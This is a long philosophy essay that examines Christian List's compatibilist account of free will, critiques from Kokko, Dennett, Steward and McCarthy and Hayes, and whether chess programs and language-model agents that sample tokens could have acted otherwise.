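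The consequence is more troubling in the diner's case. In one version, a perfectly reliable scanner in the restaurant's cellar reads her brain and prints "soup" a minute before she orders, on a sheet she never sees. If her agential history includes everything visible in her surroundings, it includes the sheet, and ordering the salad stops being possible for her when the printer runs. She could have ordered it with exactly the same brain if there had been no scanner. List can avoid this by counting only the surroundings needed to explain her choice in a theory of agency, which would exclude a sheet nobody reads. This seems the right response, but it means that some plainly visible past events may vary too. Traditional multiple-pasts compatibilists avoid this difficulty because they are not committed to holding every visible fact fixed. They can say that if the diner had ordered the salad,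 the sheet would have read "salad".

Rejecting step 2 is also less strange than it sounds. Your atoms travel with you in every history in which you visit your friend in Manchester, so rejecting the step doesn't allow you to go there while your atoms stay in London. Both you and your atoms could have been in Manchester relative to your agential past, but neither could relative to the full physical past. Wright sees no principled difference between the machine and a person. List can point to one, since his top-down argument gives us a reason to describe people by their options and no reason to describe lights that way. That explains why the coarse description matters for people, but it doesn't make it any easier to accept that the green light was possible on that occasion.

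### Holding only the agential past fixed

Sekatskaya and Gebharter restate the six-variable argument without probabilities. Someone is deciding between tea and coffee, and three physical states could realise her deliberation. One leads to tea, one to coffee and one, through some malfunction, to vodka. Her deliberation is in fact in the first state. The argument runs:

1. The physical past and the laws are fixed for the agent, so she can reach only futures that share them.
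2. Given determinism, they allow only one physical state at each later time.
3. Each physical state realises only one agential state.
4. So only one agential future is open to her, and she drinks tea.

On List's definition, all three agential histories are accessible to her, but only the actual physical history is. Sekatskaya and Gebharter find this absurd, since she cannot drink coffee unless some physical state realises her drinking it, and they conclude that the definition of agential accessibility is faulty. But each of the three agential histories has a lawful physical history that realises it. The physical history that realises her drinking coffee is inaccessible only in the sense that its past differs from her actual physical past. This mismatch in accessibility is the failure of the linking assumption, and it makes List's view inconsistent only if he also accepts step 1.

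They recommend that List give up step 1, and their reason comes from multiple realizability itself. When he says that a different physical state could have realised the same deliberation, he must be talking about possible worlds with a different physical past or different laws, because the actual past and laws allow only one realiser. They propose replacing step 1 with *Supervenient Fixity*, the principle that there is nothing an agent can do such that, if she did it, the laws or the *agential* past would have been different. Tea, coffee and vodka are then all possible for her, because their histories share her agential past.

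This revision does not change which actions are possible for anyone. An action is possible for an agent under Supervenient Fixity if and only if she performs it in some lawful physical history that shares her agential past. List's original definition amounts to the same condition, since his agential histories all come from lawful physical ones. But under the revision, List can no longer say that she could have drunk coffee with the *whole* past as it was.

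An incompatibilist may object that the woman who drinks coffee is someone else in another possible world, and that the actual woman was always going to drink tea. But an untaken alternative is never part of the actual world, even if physics is indeterministic. The libertarian's alternatives also lie in other possible histories, though these share their complete past with ours. The woman who drinks coffee has the same memories, tastes and doubts as the actual woman up to the moment of choice, and it would be odd to say that a few ions make her a different person. The incompatibilist can instead insist that the actual woman's alternatives must also match her ions, but this repeats step 1, which needs its own defence.

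The most useful comparison is therefore between List's alternatives and those that other compatibilists accept:

| View | Laws in the alternative history | Physical past | Beliefs and desires before the choice | Must psychology be indeterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple pasts, traditional form | The same | Different | May differ | No |
| Local miracle, as Lewis defends it | Slightly different | Slightly different | May differ | No |
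| Supervenient Fixity | The same | Different | The same | Yes |

In the first two rows, the diner might order the salad because she wants it more than she actually did. In the third, she orders it with exactly the same desires. Cyr and Gilley note that Lewis's view gives up the fixity of both the past and the laws, whereas List keeps the laws fixed and lets the past differ only in ways that no theory of agency would mention. Cyr and Gilley say that once List openly lets the past vary, it is the denial of a fixed past that answers van Inwagen. They are right about this, but any compatibilist who lets the past vary also has to say how far it can vary, and the distinction between levels gives List a principled limit.

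The limit also makes his view riskier. Traditional compatibilists can say that the diner could have ordered the salad even if a strict psychological law meant that her desires would lead her to order the soup, because she could have had other desires. List cannot say this, because he accepts that we would lack free will if our psychology were deterministic.

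## If several actions are possible, is the choice mere chance?

Because List needs psychology to be indeterministic, he faces an objection that traditional compatibilists can avoid. Suppose the diner orders the soup, but everything she believed, wanted and remembered was also consistent with her ordering the salad. Her agential history up to the choice is the same in both cases, so nothing in it seems to explain why she ordered the soup rather than the salad, and the choice looks like what List calls a "fluke".

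*Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2014) presents this as an apparent conflict between two common beliefs about freedom. The first is that a free action requires alternatives, so the agent's history must not settle what she does. The second is that a free action must be her own, unlike the result of a random draw. If her history permits both soup and salad in exactly the same way, it is hard to see what makes ordering soup her own choice.

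Libertarians face the same problem, usually called the problem of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the example of someone who decides to steal, although until that moment she might have decided not to. In some possible world that matches ours exactly until the decision, she decides not to steal. Nothing about her or her world before the decision explains the difference, so it is luck, and she is not responsible for what she decided. Haji (2022), in *Libertarianism and Luck*, describes how this problem arises for "modest" libertarians, who say that an agent controls an action if her reasons cause it in the right way without making it inevitable.

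In List's deterministic world, something always accounts for the difference between two choices. If the diner had ordered the salad, the ions in her brain would have been in slightly different places. Those ions belong to the brain state that realises her hesitation, so no outside force took the decision away from her. But both arrangements of ions realise the same agential state, so the difference between them has nothing to do with what she wanted. She can therefore explain why she ordered the soup and not the salad no better than the thief can explain his choice.

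List can use a libertarian reply, that reasons can make an action more likely, and help to cause it, without making it certain. The thief's desire for money explains why she stole, and if she had refrained, her desire to act rightly would have explained that. A critic can accept both explanations and still ask why she acted on the desire for money on this occasion. Alfred Mele adds that people's earlier decisions shape their character, and so partly set the probabilities of their later decisions. This doesn't apply to a child's first free choices, but Mele thinks that a child bears only slight responsibility for those.

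### Possible and endorsed

List and Rabinowicz add an *endorsement function* to List's model. Given the agent's history hₜ up to time t, the function picks out the possible continuations that the agent endorses. They leave open what endorsement is. For a rational agent, it can mean choosing an action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

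On the menu with bread, the soup had the highest total. All three orders may be possible for the diner, but the function picks out only the soup. Her history therefore supports that order and merely permits the other two. She can do otherwise, but not *with endorsement*, because that would require the function to pick out more than one course of action.

List and Rabinowicz apply this to Luther. When the imperial assembly at Worms asked him in 1521 to renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, his agential history could have continued with him either renouncing or reaffirming it. He endorsed only reaffirming it, which is how they understand "I can do no other". He was free in a negative sense, because he had an alternative, and in a positive sense, because he endorsed what he did. If a free action must be endorsed, he could have acted otherwise, but not *freely*. They accept this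 consequence and hold that free will does not require an endorsed alternative.

The model also covers people who have alternatives but cannot endorse any of them. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her children will live, or both will die. She may endorse neither option.

The endorsement function shows what is special about the soup, but not why the diner ordered it. Imagine a thousand people with exactly her agential history, of whom 900 order the soup and 100 the salad. The function picks out the soup for all thousand, so it cannot explain why she was among the 900 rather than the 100. List and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a full defence of free will would have to show that endorsement plays the right part in causing the action, which they do not attempt. But they point out that an undetermined action can still have causes, since many causes only raise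 the probability of their effects.

### The power to act against one's own judgement

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that the gap matters because freedom requires at least a reasonable degree of *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to act on the reasons one has. If your reasons favour A over B but do not settle that you will do A, you may do B instead. A one-in-a-million chance of doing B would do almost no harm, but only because you would almost never do B. When the indeterminism does have an effect, it leads you to act against your own reasons.

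Kokko then asks whether Luther could have recanted, given what he endorsed as well as the options he had. If he could, he should have said something like "I might have done otherwise, so I am lucky I did not". Whether he acted freely would also have been a matter of luck, since he did not endorse recanting. If he could not have recanted, his psychology settled what he did, and by List's own standard he had no alternative.

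*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025) raises a similar objection, though against a libertarian theory. It asks why anyone would rationally want the power to act otherwise than her character, desires and deliberation determine, since using that power would separate her from her own choice.

The answer depends on which alternatives are open. Jeppsson's *Review of "How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will"* (2023) describes three cases. In the first, she has decided to go jogging, but random indeterminism makes her watch Netflix, and she has no idea why. She agrees that this would compromise her freedom. In the second, she thinks she ought to go jogging but can't be bothered. Philosophers have traditionally counted such weak-willed actions as free. In the third, her reasons are closely balanced. Jogging is healthy, but she is tired, the weather is bad and she could run tomorrow.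 She goes jogging, although someone with the same psychology could have stayed at home, and she sees no threat to freedom in that.

When the reasons are evenly balanced, the agent can endorse either option, so List easily gets the kind of alternative he needs. Jeppsson expects Kokko to say that she might as well have tossed a coin, and replies that she may not have known how evenly the reasons were balanced until she had deliberated. But List thinks Luther had an alternative too, and Luther's reasons were not evenly balanced.

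The case of weak will partly defends open alternatives when the reasons are unequal. Luther's alternative was to betray his own judgement, but someone who stays on the sofa against her better judgement has the alternative of following it. If we think she could have gone jogging with exactly the same beliefs and desires, then psychology must sometimes leave open whether a person's judgement prevails. An agent whose judgement always prevailed would have no use for this openness, but people whose judgement sometimes fails may want it to be true that it could have prevailed. Kokko can correctly reply that they would be better off if it always did, but this is a reason to wish for a stronger will and does not show that they had no alternative.

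### Predictable choices

For List, open alternatives need not be equally likely. Choosing the salad is possible if there is even one lawful history in which the person goes on to choose it, however improbable that history is. If alternatives had to be equally likely, a person who acted reliably on her reasons would have none. We can rely on a friend to keep a promise because we know what she values, and breaking it may still be possible for her.

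Even a perfect record does not show that the alternative was impossible. Suppose that on each evening there is one chance in a thousand that the diner will order the salad, whatever she ordered before. The probability that she orders the soup on 300 evenings in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Someone who watched her on all those evenings would probably see no exception and might conclude that a strict law determined her choice.

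Unpredictability is equally poor evidence that a choice is open. A person could obey a strict psychological law so complicated that nobody could work out its consequences. She would keep surprising her friends but never have an alternative in List's sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) argues that we should not decide the matter for machines on the basis of unpredictability either. But the more predictable an agent is, the less often her alternatives affect what she does. If an alternative has a very low probability, she is unlikely to act at random, but the alternative is also remote.

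### Indeterminism among the options

Kokko's own proposal separates the options an agent considers from the *choice function*, the process that selects one of them on the basis of her reasons. A description of the options alone should be indeterministic, because only the agent's reasons should rule any of them out. The choice function should be deterministic, and so should a complete psychological description that includes both the options and the function. The diner's menu, budget and ability to speak to the waiter leave soup, salad and bread all open. Once we add her tastes and her dislike of looking stingy, only the soup remains.

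Kokko supports this with an account of deliberation. Van Inwagen held that nobody can deliberate between options while believing that only one of them is possible. Kokko answers that someone can sensibly expect to compare her options, find the best one and choose it, as long as she does not know in advance which one it will be. If she expected that any option might still occur after she had deliberated, deliberating would have little point.

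Some psychological laws would still take away freedom on this proposal. Kokko imagines a kleptomaniac, Alice, who always tries to steal when she is in a shop, whatever reasons she has not to. The law behind her stealing limits her because it holds regardless of her reasons. She would not be limited by a law that led her from her best reasons to the corresponding action, since acting that way is just being reasonable. This distinction also weakens List's support for his own view. He observes that we think people less responsible if their psychology left them only one possible action. That seems right about Alice, but few of us would excuse a cruel remark because the speaker's settled contempt guaranteed it.

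The proposal would make freedom compatible with a deterministic psychology, but it gives up List's claim that the diner could have ordered the salad with her whole agential history as it was. She could have ordered it only if we hold just part of that history fixed, as the strengthened conditional reading does when it lets passing desires vary but keeps character and phobias the same. Kokko also has to decide which parts of a mind count as reasons and which as obstacles. He puts Alice's compulsion among the limits on her options and says that the choice function has to be normatively appropriate, so we would need a view about what makes a reason good before we could say what was possible for anyone. He recognises that his proposal is probably not how List understands his own theory, but thinks it preserves the idea that free will is a higher-level phenomenon.

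### What a deterministic psychology would look like

If List keeps his own definition, a deterministic psychology would refute the claim that people have free will. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky defends something close to such a psychology in his book *Determined*. According to Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, Sapolsky holds that a person's beliefs, desires and other cognitive states at any moment together determine what she will do, even if physics is not deterministic. Mitchell objects that Sapolsky's evidence concerns the separate influence of genes, early development and past experience on patterns of behaviour. Nobody disputes these influences, but factors that each make an action more likely need not together guarantee it.

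Mitchell's positive case is less secure. He argues that a brain with limited time and information often cannot rank several possible actions, so the person sometimes just has to pick one. This makes Jeppsson's balanced cases look common, although an unnoticed mood or habit might still settle every pick. He also claims that cognitive processes could be deterministic only if the neural and physical processes beneath them were. That is false as a general claim about levels. Computer circuits are full of electrical noise, but engineers design them so that small fluctuations do not change the result of a calculation. Noise in neurons is therefore evidence for open choices only if it sometimes changes what people do.

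To establish a deterministic psychology, researchers would need a theory, stated in terms of beliefs, desires, memories and circumstances, on which each complete agential history allows only one next action. They could not test it by putting someone through the same history twice, because she would remember the first time. Nor could they find two people with the same complete history. They would need indirect evidence: as they measured more psychological variables, the variation their theory left unexplained would have to shrink towards zero, including for people and choices they had not used to build it.

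### Missing variables

List doubts that this will happen because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of how we behave. This is a weak reason, since those factors leave out almost everything in an agential state. Two people with similar genes and schooling can differ in what they ate yesterday, what they can afford and how they feel about the waiter.

Suppose that psychologists find 100 diners who match on everything they measured, and that 60 order the soup and 40 the salad. At least three explanations would fit:

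| What separates the two groups | Was the salad open, in List's sense, to those who ordered the soup? |
|---|---|
| The 60 remember a disappointing salad and the 40 do not | No |
| The agential histories match, but the ions in the diners' brains differ | Yes |
| The complete physical histories match too | Yes |

The psychologists would see the same 60–40 split in each case. If they asked about past salads and discovered the bad memory, they would know that a missing variable had caused at least this variation. If they found nothing, they would have ruled out only one of thousands of possible memories.

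List's view would have better support if decades of research on moods, memories and habits left some choices unexplained, but a brain scan could predict them from a feature with no psychological meaning. Several actions would then appear possible given a person's psychological state, but only one given their physical state. Many people would take such a scanner as proof that nobody has free will, but for List it would be a reason to think that we do. It would be hard to show that the feature had no psychological meaning, since researchers might come to describe it as an unnoticed craving for something warm.

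## In what sense could a deterministic program have acted differently?

We can return a computer program to the exact state it was in before a choice, which psychologists cannot do with a person. We save the computer's entire memory just before a chess program moves, let it move, then restore the memory and run the program again. A deterministic program will make the same move every time, which seems to imply that it could not have made any other. Yet chess players often say that a program could have castled, and programmers need to know what their programs can do. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of "could" that make such remarks true without relying on List's model.

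### Exact replays and small changes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends one of these accounts in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and, with Christopher Taylor, in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010). On their view, "this could have happened" is true relative to a set of possible worlds, X, if the thing happens in at least one of them. On the *narrow method*, X contains only worlds that are exactly like ours at some moment and obey the same laws. If determinism is true, only the actual world qualifies. On the *broad method*, which Dennett recommends, X also contains worlds that differ slightly from ours at that moment.

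*Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward 2006) describes one of his reasons. We say that a steamship travelling at 20 knots can do 25. On the narrow method it can do only 20, because that is its speed in the one world that method includes. This answer is not useful to anyone who wants to know about the ship.

The best-known example comes from J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it under "conditions as they precisely were", and that further experiments might confirm this. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010), a blog summary of Taylor and Dennett's article, points out that any further putts would take place in slightly different conditions, so Austin's evidence fits the broad method better. Taylor and Dennett also warn against making X too large. If Austin were a hopeless golfer, there would still be possible worlds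 in which years of lessons had made him a champion, but these would not show that he could have holed the putt.

### Two chess programs

Taylor and Dennett apply this to two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The programs vary their play using pseudo-random numbers, so restarting the computer would reproduce the whole series of games, move for move. But the games within the series differ, and these differences show what each program is able to do.

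Suppose two chess programs, in separate games, reach the same position, in which castling is legal. Program A lists its legal moves and calculates several moves ahead from each. It gives castling a score of 0.4 and a knight move a score of 0.5, and moves the knight. Program B also moves the knight, but its programmer left castling switched off by mistake in the code that lists legal moves, so B never castles.

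If we replay the exact state, both programs move the knight every time, and we learn nothing about the difference between them. If we slightly vary the position or the time allowed for calculation, A castles in some runs and B never does. So on the broad method, A could have castled and B could not. This is useful to know because an opponent should prepare for A to castle, and B's programmer has a mistake to correct.

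The same variations help explain the two moves. Taylor and Dennett think that when we call one event the cause of another, we care most about whether the second would have happened without the first. The full contents of memory guaranteed both knight moves, but A would have castled if castling had scored higher, whereas no score could have made B castle.

A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2005) offers a simpler account, in which a chess program "considers options" even though its move is determined, much as a person does before she has made up her mind. The Boylston Chess Club (2005) reposted the argument and explained its sense of "could", in which "the computer could make this move" means that the move is a legal option. But castling is legal for B too, so this sense does not distinguish the programs.

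The broad method does distinguish A and B, but only if we already know which changes count as small. B's mistake might be one wrong bit in a setting, while a different random seed might change dozens of bits. Counted in bits, the world in which B castles is closer to ours than many of the worlds in which A does. We exclude that world because the setting is part of the program whose abilities we are testing and the seed is not. So the broad method, like List's, depends on a description that separates what matters about the agent from incidental detail.

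In Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, a critic objects to Taylor and Dennett's claim that genuine randomness would add no worthwhile possibilities. If the computer got its random numbers from a quantum process, it would not replay the same games after a restart. A fast enough computer could also work out the rule behind a pseudo-random sequence, which is why such sequences are less secure for encryption. The difference would matter in chess against an opponent who had worked out the seed and could predict every move. But genuine randomness would not let B castle or give A any new moves.

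### Could, would and might

Dennett also uses a computer program to argue that determinism does not make everything inevitable. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule and the starting grid fix the whole future. Yet the grid can contain "gliders", patterns that travel across it, and "eaters", which destroy gliders and then return to their original shape. Some patterns avoid collisions that would destroy other patterns. Dennett concludes that harm in a deterministic world is sometimes avoidable, and therefore not inevitable.

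Steward considers two interpretations. If Dennett means that the collisions that never happen are avoidable, no incompatibilist will disagree, because incompatibilists claim only that what *does* happen is inevitable. If he means that those collisions could have happened, he needs the broad method, and then "inevitable" also has a broad and a narrow sense. Determinism makes everything inevitable only in the narrow sense. But people who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in their actual situation, and Steward thinks Dennett needs to give them a reason to stop worrying about the narrow sense.

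The chess programs supply part of a reason. The narrow method gives the same answer for every deterministic program, so it can't help anyone compare them. But we should expect the same answer for everyone if determinism took alternatives away from everyone. The broad method's usefulness explains why engineers adopt it, but doesn't show that it captures what freedom requires. Dennett allows that his view may differ only in terminology from that of a "hard" determinist who denies free will but accepts something very like it. Jerry Fodor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (*Why would Mother Nature bother?*), replies that if what one person calls being determined is what another calls being free, the second person's freedom is just the first person's determinism.

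Steward also doubts that possible worlds can give the meaning of "could have". Looking at similar worlds shows us what would or might have happened. A hopeless golfer might hole a short putt, since he does so by luck in some similar world, but he lacks the ability. Likewise, a program that picks at random from its legal moves might play a brilliant sacrifice, but we would not say that it can find one. Kenny's lucky spelling of "seize" raises the same problem for List.

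Steward proposes that "Austin could have holed the putt" attributes to him an ability that he had at the time and that made success likely. By analogy, we could say, without imagining any other world, that A had the ability to castle because its list of moves, its calculations and its scores were all in the computer's memory when it moved the knight. But Steward is not a compatibilist. She thinks that the Game of Life contains no alternative possibilities, and that if exactly one future is physically possible, our everyday claims about what could have happened are false, which gives us reason to doubt determinism. A compatibilist can accept her account of ability and reject her incompatibilism, since A's list of moves would be in the memory whether or not physics was deterministic.

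### Cutting the output

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to build a program that decides what to do by working out the results of the different actions it can take (*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, 1969). Such a program needs an exact sense of "can" in which several actions are open to it even though it is deterministic.

They represent the world as a system of connected machines, or automata. Each automaton's state determines the signals it sends to others, and its state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its outgoing signals and replace them with inputs that we set. The automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of these inputs would eventually put the whole system into a state that meets the condition. We consider the effects of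 its possible outputs and ignore whatever determines which output it will actually send.

Take a robot in a room with two doors. The left door is open and leads to a corridor, and the right door is locked. The robot can send its motors one of two signals, LEFT or RIGHT, and a fixed circuit makes it send RIGHT every time, so it drives up to the locked door and stays in the room. If we cut the wire to the motors and send the signals ourselves, we get these results:

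| Signal | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|
| LEFT | In the corridor |
| RIGHT | In the room, at the locked door |

The robot can therefore reach the corridor, although it never will. It cannot get through the right-hand door, because no sequence of signals would take it through.

McCarthy and Hayes give a numerical example with three automata that all start in state 0. At the first step, the second automaton adds its own state (0), the first automaton's signal (2) and twice the third's signal (0), so it goes to state 2. After that it counts upwards, so it is never in state 1. If the first automaton had sent 1 instead of 2, the second would have gone to state 1. So the first automaton can put the second in state 1, but the third cannot, because any signal it sent would only add to the 2.

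Signals from outside the system complicate the definition. Suppose somebody now unlocks one of the two doors and locks the other, a light shows the robot which one is open, and its battery lasts for only one attempt. No single output would get the robot out whichever door was open, but following the light always would. McCarthy and Hayes define one sense of "can" that requires a fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever happens outside, so the robot cannot leave, and another that lets its outputs depend on what it receives, so it can. They do not know which is preferable. In both senses, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system and not on what it is like inside, so the robot with the fixed circuit can leave the room if a far more sophisticated robot in its place could.

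This seems wrong for the chess programs. If we disconnect B from the board and enter the castling move ourselves, the move is legal, so B can castle. McCarthy and Hayes discuss a similar difficulty about people and deal with it by moving the cut. If we cut at a person's joints, we have to say that he can jump over a building, since some movement of his joints would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that run to his muscles, the limits of his muscles count, but he can still ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, because some sequence of nerve signals would keep him upright. If we cut further back, at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it.

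We can divide each program into a part that lists the legal moves and a part that selects one, and treat the choice from the list as the input. In this sense, A can castle because castling is on its list, and B cannot because castling is not on its list.

Whatever lies between the cut and the world limits what the agent can do, and we ignore what lies behind the cut. Danielle can pick up the blond puppy if we cut at her muscles, since her phobia lies behind the cut. To say that she cannot, we would have to count the phobia as a limit. McCarthy and Hayes note that even a cut at the organ of will would not explain "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". We could keep narrowing the notion until a person could do only what he actually does, which would make "can" superfluous. They conclude that there is no single best notion, and that people sometimes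 use more than one in the same sentence.

The results also depend on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who sees a meeting as two automata, one made of all the heads and the other of all the bodies. They reply that only a small proportion of systems can be divided into two parts that exchange few signals, so if a system does divide that way, a second, essentially different division is very unlikely to work as well. They infer that our division of the world into people and things has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status". This is a good reason to draw a boundary around each person, but it is less help in deciding how to divide a person into parts, since the parts of a brain exchange a great many signals. Dividing A is easier to justify, if its programmer wrote the listing and the selecting of moves as separate parts.

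### Comparing predicted results

McCarthy and Hayes argue that a program reasoning about what it can do may appropriately treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve, because it has not yet computed what it will do. They add that it could learn from mistakes in the same way, by working out what would have happened if it had sent different signals.

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, bases a theory of free will on this process. A deterministic system has free will in his sense if it first computes the actions it could take and the consequences of each, then decides which consequences are preferable and performs the action that leads to them. He states the theory in situation calculus, a logical notation from the 1969 paper, in which *result(p, σ, s)* stands for the situation that follows if p does σ in situation s.

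Suppose a second robot stands in the room with the left door open and the right door locked, and its task is to guard the room. It computes *result(robot, LEFT, s)*, in which it is in the corridor, and *result(robot, RIGHT, s)*, in which it is still in the room. Its program ranks staying above leaving, so it sends RIGHT. The robot with the fixed circuit sends the same signal, but only the guard has simple deterministic free will. McCarthy (2000) opens an earlier paper on free will for robots with the motto "I can, but I won't", which describes the guard well. He argues there that useful robots will need a kind of free will, and that some agents have more of it than others.

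McCarthy counts chess programs as having simple deterministic free will, but he thinks almost no animal behaviour shows it, because this kind of free will requires comparing the consequences of actions. He judges by a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour, so a program that looked up every move in a prepared table might play exactly as A does without having free will of this kind. A and B both compare moves, but only A has castling as an option.

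These options exist in the program's model of the world, which may be wrong. If the guard's map showed the right-hand door as open, the guard would compare two ways out of the room, one of which did not exist. Zamora similarly suggested that people need only imagine alternatives in order to choose. For the guard, we can exclude such false options by combining McCarthy's theory with the 1969 definition, so that an action is an option only if the program considers it and sending the corresponding signal would bring it about.

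McCarthy attributes the sensation of free will to the first stage's use of a *non-determinist* theory, in which several actions are possible. List also holds that our theories of agency allow several actions, but he believes these theories are literally true of the agent. For McCarthy, the non-determinist theory is a computational device that a deterministic mechanism uses to make its choice.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) approach the question through the limits on what a system can compute. They conclude that a deterministic entity cannot have free will as people usually understand it, but can "rightly and firmly" believe that it has free will. These two claims are consistent only if the entity believes in a different kind of free will from the one people usually have in mind.

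### What changes and what stays the same

The accounts differ in how the imagined alternative departs from what actually happened:

| Account | What varies | What stays fixed | Does it need multiple realizability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad method | Small details of the starting state, possibly including the agent's reasons | The laws, and most of the starting state | No |
| Cutting the output | The signals that the agent sends | The present state of everything, and the rules for everything except the agent's output | No |
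| Comparing predicted results | The action, within the program's own predictions | The situation as the program represents it | No |
| Agential possibility | Physical details that a theory of agency ignores | The laws and the whole agential history | Yes |

The broad method resembles traditional multiple-pasts compatibilism, since the alternative has a slightly different past. Cutting the output is closer to local-miracle compatibilism, because the past stays the same but the agent sends a signal that its rules do not produce. McCarthy and Hayes use the cut only to work out the effects of a robot's signals, and never suggest that the robot could break its rules.

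Only List's account requires several physical states to realise the same agential state. Suppose the fixed-circuit robot, its room and its doors could each start in only one physical state. On the 1969 definition, the robot could still reach the corridor, but List's model would contain only one history and so no alternative.

List's test is also the hardest for program A to pass. A moves the knight because that move scores 0.5 and castling scores 0.4. On the broad method A could have castled, since it castles in slightly different positions. It can also castle if we cut between listing and selecting, and castling is one of the options whose results it compared. But suppose A always plays the move with the highest score, and the position and the scores are part of its agential state. Then A does not castle in any history with the same agential past, so List would have to say A could not have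 castled, however carefully it calculated the consequences.

Defenders of all these accounts would accept that A was never going to castle, though someone may raise this as an objection. A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions objects to the broad method on the grounds that the other worlds are imaginary and nobody can choose to go to them, but the same is true of the libertarian's untaken alternatives. The objection is stronger when the worlds differ in whatever produced the choice. If A castles only in worlds where castling scores higher, "A could have castled" comes close to meaning "A would have castled if it had scored the moves differently". That is a version of the conditional reading, with the weaknesses that List finds in it.

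Cutting the output suspends the process that, according to the objector, left A with only one possible move. McCarthy and Hayes can reply that if we include that process among the limits, "can" means no more than "does". But this is true only in a deterministic world. In an indeterministic one, an agent could have done something else even with every detail fixed, and incompatibilists think determinism takes away this ability. McCarthy's later theory does not give a deterministic program that ability either, but it explains why such a program would need to compare actions it will never perform.

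List claims more than the others because he holds that an agent could have acted differently with all its reasons unchanged. So his claim can be false of a particular program, and it is false of A. But suppose A's programmer adds a small pseudo-random number to each score before A selects a move, so that some seeds lead to castling and others to the knight move. If these numbers are part of A's agential state, as the scores are, A still has no alternative. If they are as incidental to A as the position of an ion is to the diner, A could have castled.

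## Can a language model take different actions from the same beliefs and goals?

A language model's next token usually depends partly on a pseudo-random draw, like the move of the chess program that adds a small pseudo-random number to each score. If we can describe a language-model agent in terms of beliefs and goals, which is open to dispute, then whether it could have acted differently in List's sense depends on whether the same beliefs and goals can occur with different random numbers or different words in the model's input.

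### From scores to tokens

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a model produces a token by using the example of a customer-support agent that handles refund disputes. The model's input is its *context*, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the surrounding software has retrieved and the results of earlier actions. From the context, the model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the *temperature*, the probability of token i is:

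*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

Hydari and Iqbal work this out for a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each of which stands for a whole action. (A real model would need several tokens to write an action's name.)

| Action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass the case to a human | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
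| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Under *greedy* choice, often called "temperature zero", the decoder (the software that selects each token) always takes the most probable token, so this agent looks up the order. Under *sampling*, the decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and finds the action whose stretch of the line contains it. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is at most 0.637 and passes the case to a human if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, as with a draw of 0.7. At T = 0.5, the stretch for looking up the order extends to 0.869, so the agent looks up the order on the same draw.

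Each selected token joins the context, so one different token can change everything that follows. If the agent passes the case on instead of looking up the order, its tools return a different result, and it makes its next decision in a different context.

Token-level determinism requires fixing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the exact tokens in the context, the decoding rule and its settings, the state of the random number generator, and how the hardware and software carry out the arithmetic. As Hydari and Iqbal show, this is enough because two copies of a model that match in all these respects compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number and select the same token. They then have the same context and generator state for the next token, and so on to the end of the text, so sampling is compatible with determinism.

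An agent's behaviour also depends on things outside the model, such as database entries and web pages, which can change even when the seed is fixed. But if an agent denies a refund because the order record has changed, its visible circumstances have changed too, so this is not a case of different actions from the same agential state.

### Why greedy choice can still vary

Even under greedy choice, a commercial model may give different answers to the same request. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because 0.1 is too small to affect the stored sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

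Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation to changes in batch size. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a different batch size, the graphics chip may add numbers in a different order, and the scores may differ in their last digits. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, this can change which one comes first. Many engineers had blamed the variation on the chips themselves, which do thousands of additions at once and might finish them in a different order each time. But when Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, he got exactly the same result every time.

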